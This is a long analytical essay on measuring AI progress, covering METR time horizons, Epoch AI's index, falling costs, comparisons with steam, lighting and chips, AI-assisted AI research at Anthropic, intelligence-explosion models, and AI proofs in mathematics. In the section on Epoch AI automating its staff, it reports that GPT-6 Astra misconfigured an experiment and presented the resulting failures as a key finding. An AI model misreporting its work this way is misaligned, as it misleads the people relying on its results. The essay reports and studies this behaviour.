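Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the probability is exactly one half. As an invented example, take a system with a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
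| 8 hours | 23% |

This system would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so it is much less useful to someone who needs reliable work than the two-hour figure suggests.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last group.

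METR likens its human experts to new hires or freelancers, who have never seen the project. An employee who knows the project well would often finish sooner. So a system with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do what such an employee does in two hours.

### Doubling every seven months, then every four

METR's long-run doubling time is 196 days, but the January 2026 revision gave 131 days (just over four months) since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) since 2024. The November update gave about 3.6 months.

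The drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 has two causes of about equal size. On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so 31 days of the drop come from looking at a later period. The other 34 come mainly from changes to the tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. The two estimates cover mostly the same models, but on the new set the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, making the trend steeper.

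Some doublings are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so some of the rapid growth in those years was less impressive than it looked.

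In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

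The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 only shifts the date when models reach a given level by about five months in either direction.

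An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR hired stronger experts for harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### Judgment and slow feedback

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. So for the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Models did worse on work that depends on judgment than on programming.

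Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the article, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't explain how a design can pass the bar without being useful. The ratings suggest that models are improving at this kind of work, though from a low level.

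Training methods help explain the difference. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can check a program or a numerical answer in seconds, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems. But finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months of work.

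METR used tasks from both ends of this range when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. One was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which is scored by time (METR, 2026). Another used a collection of arguments that people had rated, where human judgment is the only standard.

The research group Epoch AI found the same pattern when it tested whether AI progress had sped up. It found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It saw no clear acceleration on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure and could have missed a change.

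A doubling time of about four months is thus a good estimate for long technical tasks that a computer can grade. No comparable estimate exists for work that requires judgment, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends for that work to remain hard to establish.

### Epoch AI's index and the cost of a given result

Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A model gains more from doing well on tests where other models score poorly, and new tests can replace old ones that have become too easy. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

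According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but was ahead on software engineering. The best public models therefore gained 20 points in the fourteen months before GPT-5 and 16 points in the roughly thirteen months after it. On this measure, they kept improving at about the same pace or slightly more slowly.

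Anthropic's own progress, by contrast, appears to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra drew on, is based on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. Both results are compatible with the index, since a company that starts behind the leader can improve faster than the leading score does. But outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

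Another measure of progress is how quickly the price of a given result falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and from competition between AI companies. To remove these effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall implied that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, so the computing needed for a given result halved about every seven and a half months.

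This is close to the estimate cited by Baily and colleagues, that the cost of training a given model halved about every eight months. But an average can hide large differences between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the amount of computing used. A university laboratory with a few chips would therefore have seen much slower progress than a large AI company.

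### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI a selection of his work tasks, and it failed all of them. If test scores carried over fully to ordinary work, the best models should be able to do most of what a research organisation's employees do at their computers.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version from October. They gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

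The mistakes often had little to do with technical skill. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

A second round followed in November with newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as its predecessor, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 a few weeks earlier, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two new models have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, so the index would not have predicted which one was better at Epoch AI's work.

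These results are good evidence that a long time horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee, but weaker evidence that progress is slow. Counting only passes leaves out improvement below the pass mark, and a model that goes from 65 to 82 percent leaves its user much less to fix. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so later scores look worse than they would have on the full set. The tests cover only one small organisation, whose staff both chose the tasks and judged the work.

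Data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work provides similar evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons in this data with those expected from the models' index scores. At 80 percent reliability, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

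The expected horizons in that comparison are extrapolations from another test, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. METR has long warned that horizons could vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. A constant gap would only mean that real work lags METR's tasks by some number of months. It would be more serious if horizons on real work were growing more slowly, because the lag would keep getting longer. Four months of data from one company can't establish slower growth, but it is the most important thing to watch for in future reports of this kind.

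### Steam engines, light, chips and solar panels

Earlier technologies have published records of improvement too. According to Crafts's figures, the work a steam engine did with a pound of coal doubled about every fifty years between Newcomen's time and the early twentieth century.

The economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light from 1800 to 1992 in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). In 1992 prices, 1,000 lumen-hours of light cost about $4.30 from tallow candles in 1800 and an eighth of a cent from a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives that much light in about an hour and a quarter.

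Solar panels improved faster. Their price fell from $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation (Roser 2020, *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?*). The usual measure for computer chips is Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, a doubling almost exactly every two years.

| Technology | What improved | Period | Time to double |
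|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Work per pound of coal | 1712 to early 1900s | 50 years |
| Steam power in Lancashire | Power for a given price | 1830–1910 | 34 years |
| Lighting | Light for a given price | 1800–1992 | 16 years |
| Solar panels | Capacity for a given price | 1976–2019 | 5 years |
| Graphics processors | Computing for a given price | 2007–2024 | 35 months |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2021 | 24 months |
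| AI models | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 6.5 months |
| AI models | Use of a model with a given test score, for a given price | Recent years | 3.6–5 months |

The table's figures for AI and the steam engine measure different things, so they don't show that AI improves 90 times as fast. A mill owner whose engine became twice as efficient burned half as much coal for the same work. The value of a longer time horizon depends on the tasks a business has. An increase from two hours to four could transform one business and be useless to another whose tasks take either ten minutes or a month.

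The choice of unit can even change whether AI appears to improve faster or slower than solar panels did. Percentage growth on Epoch AI's index is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but it would make AI the slower of the two. The best score rose from 150 to 166 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or by 11 percent in about a year, while solar panels improved by an average of about 14 percent a year.

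Some measures of progress also have a limit. A pound of good coal contains enough energy for about five horsepower-hours. Engines of the early twentieth century burned 2 pounds per horsepower-hour, so they were already about 10 percent efficient, and engineers could improve on that by at most a factor of ten. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the length of task an AI system can complete.

The fairest way to compare AI with light and solar panels is by how quickly the same product became cheaper. AI has still become cheaper far faster, though "the same product" is harder to define for AI. A lumen from a bulb is as good as one from a candle, but two models with the same test score may differ a lot in other work, especially if the developer of the cheaper one trained it on questions similar to those on the test.

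The AI figures also cover only a few years, during which developers greatly increased the computing power they used for training. Older technologies had periods of fast improvement too. According to Roser, the price of electricity from new solar plants fell by 89 percent between 2009 and 2019, halving about every three years. AI's pace could slow once companies can no longer afford to increase computing power so quickly.

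None of these problems is big enough to explain why time horizons have grown faster than Moore's law on the kind of work METR tests. METR's long-run doubling time would have to be wrong by a factor of almost four for the two to have grown at the same rate. Changing the tasks moved its estimate for recent years by about a fifth, and ErnestScribbler's corrections moved the doubling time by less than a tenth. We still don't know whether AI's ability to do messier work is also improving faster than chips did.

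For the economy, the price figures may matter more than the time horizons. Steam power in Lancashire became five times cheaper between 1830 and 1910, and many businesses had good reason to wait for the price to fall. The price of using AI of a given quality falls by as much in one year, even at the slower of the two rates that Gundlach and colleagues found. A firm that finds AI too expensive today should not have to wait long, but it will still have to reorganise its work, as factory owners had to rearrange their factories even when motors became cheaper.

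## AI used to build better AI

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, such as writing programs and running experiments, whereas people had to work out every improvement to engines and motors themselves. If a better system speeds up that work, the next improvement comes sooner and speeds it up again. This feedback loop is the main reason to expect AI to break the historical pattern. Without it, AI would still be getting cheaper unusually fast, but people would set the pace of its improvement.

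*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. In its full form, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI designs and builds its own successor without humans directing the work. But many people use the term more loosely. METR (2026) describes writers who apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Other writers METR describes reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

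Steam and computers had weaker feedback loops of their own. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines. Later engines drove the machine tools that cut parts for their successors. This made engines cheaper to build and run, but it didn't help anyone think of a better design. Computers came closer, because engineers need them to lay out modern chips. Even so, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, no faster than before, and the industry had to keep adding researchers to maintain that pace. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

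### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 4, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on the use of AI to build better AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. People typed only part of the rest, since some of it was automatically generated. But the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of the time saved, because someone still has to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

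The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to this for four years, so the gain was the value of the fixes, which may have been much less than the value of four years of an engineer's work.

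In March, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold speed-up is very unlikely. Such a speed-up would make employees as productive as if they had no AI but four hours for every real hour, including for meetings and thinking. Respondents may instead have been thinking of the number of scripts and experiments they finished, which can quadruple without research advancing four times as fast.

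Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and has to speed up the program without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves and don't carry over to real training.

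*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise a program with a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it fills baskets quickly in a fresh orchard and then needs people to pick the rest. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that AI companies use to train their best models, so an agent would probably bring far smaller gains there than in a program that few people have worked on.

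Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases and that of Mythos Preview in 64 percent.

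Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made mistakes, so this result does not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, though with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

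In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents investigate how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents came up with every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

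The business professor Ethan Mollick thought the report contained some marketing as well as sincere beliefs. Anthropic sells Claude and sold shares to the public later that year, so it had an interest in making Claude look useful. However, most of the reasons to discount the report's figures come from its own text and footnotes.

### The slowest step

As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic's staff struggled to review it all, and human review became a bottleneck. Computer scientists describe this effect with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

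1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most five times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Upper limit |
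|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the 28-day project, people spend 71 percent of the time on steps that AI doesn't speed up. Making the AI's part twice as fast again would save only four days, while extending AI's help to most of the remaining steps would save far more. So an AI company that already gets its code with very little effort gains more from models with better judgment than from models that program faster. METR and Epoch AI found that judgment was the models' weakest area.

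Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, a researcher who can get code with little effort will use more of it, for example by trying five versions of an idea instead of choosing one. METR's Thomas Kwa allowed for this in a calculation, published in July, of what eight times as much code implies for research (METR, 2026). Kwa treated research as a combination of coding and other work, and assumed that researchers divide their time between the two as well as possible. If coding took up half their time before AI, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research output. The result stays between 2.7 and 2.9 whether extra code is a fairly good or a rather poor substitute for other work.

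If code could not replace any other work, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that it can replace some, unless much of the code has little value. That possibility is a serious weakness of the estimate, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with its assumptions.

### Trials with programmers

Experiments on people at work can avoid such assumptions. In METR's trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster. Their mistake is a reason to distrust polls like Anthropic's.

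In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. A growing number of developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who agreed probably benefited less from it, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task took. It called the new data unreliable but judged from conversations with developers that AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

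In May, respondents to a METR survey (2026) said AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Both figures can be right if AI mostly speeds up the less valuable parts of a job. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the trial, which ran at about that time, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The respondents may have been doing work better suited to AI than the developers in the trial, or, like those developers, they may have overestimated how much AI helped. METR staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

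METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants could use AI. Each had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing one further). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

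The 1.8 figure is the advantage of one AI model over an older one, while the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll is over using no AI, so the two don't contradict each other. An advantage of 1.8 is large for models released about four months apart. But the task suited AI unusually well, since the participants could measure their success just by timing the program.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

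METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, starts from the results of research, because models should improve faster if AI speeds up the whole process of building them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

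The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

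Mowshowitz notes that including models Anthropic had not released also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates AI's share at about 80 percent and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. Its other reasons are mostly secret. METR says that Anthropic removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, but readers can't see that evidence to judge whether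 they agree with METR's interpretation.

Anthropic's earlier estimate, in August, was lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in that version.

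The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show exactly when a company crosses that threshold.

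METR found that AI is still well short of full recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR explains that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

I think the acceleration is probably real, since nearly every analysis finds one, but a doubling is less certain than the headlines suggest. The acceleration surprised some people who know the field well. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

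### When faster research keeps getting faster

Research that runs twice as fast as before need not go on accelerating. As researchers make the easier improvements, the remaining ones tend to take more work, and this can cancel out the help from better AI. Economists describe the contest between the two with an equation:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort from people or AI, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much additional effort helps, and is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as good, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

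When people do the research, R rises as companies hire. If AI does it all, better software amounts to more or better researchers, so suppose that R rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), which rises over time only if a is larger than b, or in other words if a/b exceeds 1. Every doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the previous one. With b at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one year, small differences in a lead to quite different futures:

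| a | a/b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 times as long | 13.9 years | 24 months |

If a/b is slightly above 1, progress accelerates gradually at first. Taken literally, the equation with a = 0.6 implies infinitely good software after about 15 years. That is impossible, so a/b would have to fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits.

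Epoch AI has estimated a/b for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from March 2025. They conclude that if AI automated AI research completely, the feedback could well outweigh the growing difficulty. AI progress would then speed up considerably even if companies got no more chips.

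A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), uses a central value of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. As the table shows, a ratio of 1.2 wouldn't compress progress that much by itself. Most of the effect comes from assuming that full automation would immediately make research several times faster.

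These estimates require counts of research effort over many years, which nobody kept at the time, and they assume that AI research behaves like work on chess programs or image recognition. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is too wide to determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

The history of computer chips suggests that the ratio may not be the most important part of the argument. From 1971 to 2014, transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, doubled only about four times. Steady growth under those conditions implies an a/b of about five, far above the threshold. Progress in chips still didn't accelerate, because R did not rise in step with A. Faster chips gave engineers better tools but did not replace them. The equation predicts acceleration for AI only if better models can take over nearly all of a researcher's job, including the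 judgment that models have so far lacked. While people still do an essential part of the job, that part limits how far R can rise.

### Computing power for experiments

AI that could think as well as the best researchers would still have to test its ideas, and testing a new way to train models takes many chips. If a company suddenly had a million such AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

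Economists ask how well research labour can replace computing power. Choosing experiments carefully can make up for some missing chips, but perhaps not for many. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour can readily replace computing power. In a second model, which accounts for useful experiments getting bigger along with the leading AI models, it hardly can. An intelligence explosion could happen without more chips if the first model is right, but would stop early if the second is, and the data were not enough to decide between them.

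Supporters of the explosion argument reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. The gains in algorithmic efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues measured support this. But most past gains came from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, so researchers limited to small experiments could have underestimated it. If the next big idea is similar, small experiments won't be enough to find it.

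The same issue affects METR's figure of 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power. METR ruled out growth in the compute used for training models, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much labour with the same chips gives 3.5 times the progress. If labour and chips increase together, labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80 percent to about 44. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half and sees this as an argument for rules that limit research compute.

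If AI did cause nearly all of the acceleration, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra's explanation assumes that growing training compute and better software each used to supply half of the progress. For total progress to double while training compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that four to nine times the labour would be needed at the start. Because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

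A tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, software needs to improve only 1.8 times as fast. That requires about three times the labour, close to the 2.8 implied by Kwa's calculation, and any increase in experiment compute would reduce the labour required further. I find three easier to believe than ten because the best public models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own research staff. But Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, and its researchers presumably assign AI the tasks it does well.

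Data and the computing power to run many AI agents could also become bottlenecks. METR did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. At Anthropic, it found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the best-known forecasts of AI being used to build better AI. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI becomes better than any human programmer in early 2027. The AI then speeds up research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of the year. At the end of 2025, the group published a new model and pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding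 by several years, partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

In early 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model. This version projected that AI research would be almost fully automated in about 2032 (METR, 2026).

METR's findings at Anthropic have again led some forecasters to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz thinks the measured acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But such extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to choose research directions as steadily as it learned to write code. METR's evidence of faster progress can't support that assumption because it comes mostly from well-defined tasks.

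Anthropic's pace of research over the next year will be better evidence than any of these forecasts. As research problems get harder, AI has to help more just to keep research at twice its old speed. If the pace is still about double in late 2027, better AI will only have kept up with harder problems. If it reaches three or four times the old speed without a matching increase in computing power, that would be strong evidence that each improvement in AI is speeding up the next.

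## Mathematics and the sciences: where research has sped up

A general acceleration would require AI to speed up research in fields far from AI itself. By late 2026, AI had clearly done so in mathematics. The evidence from medicine, materials and robotics is much weaker, mainly because researchers in those fields have to make and test physical things.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

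*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures the change by counting how many famous open problems have been resolved. Its author, Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, ranked the problems by how often research papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year, so the pace rose at least 65-fold.

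According to Binder's figures, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems in mathematics were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved only seven of them, and AI systems or people working with them resolved the other 88. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

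Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's share might have been expected to be higher, because computers are good at searching and a single exception disproves a claim about all numbers.

A list of famous problems can still make AI look more capable than it is, because AI companies have good reason to aim their best models at problems that make headlines. OpenAI's release of October 6 covered a broader set of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63 percent of these results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Within days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider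 this normal for research at this level.

The computing cost of the October results was estimated very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each, excluding failed attempts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI published ten earlier proofs at under $2,000 each. In October there were almost ten failures for every result. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, or at most a couple of months of a young mathematician's salary.

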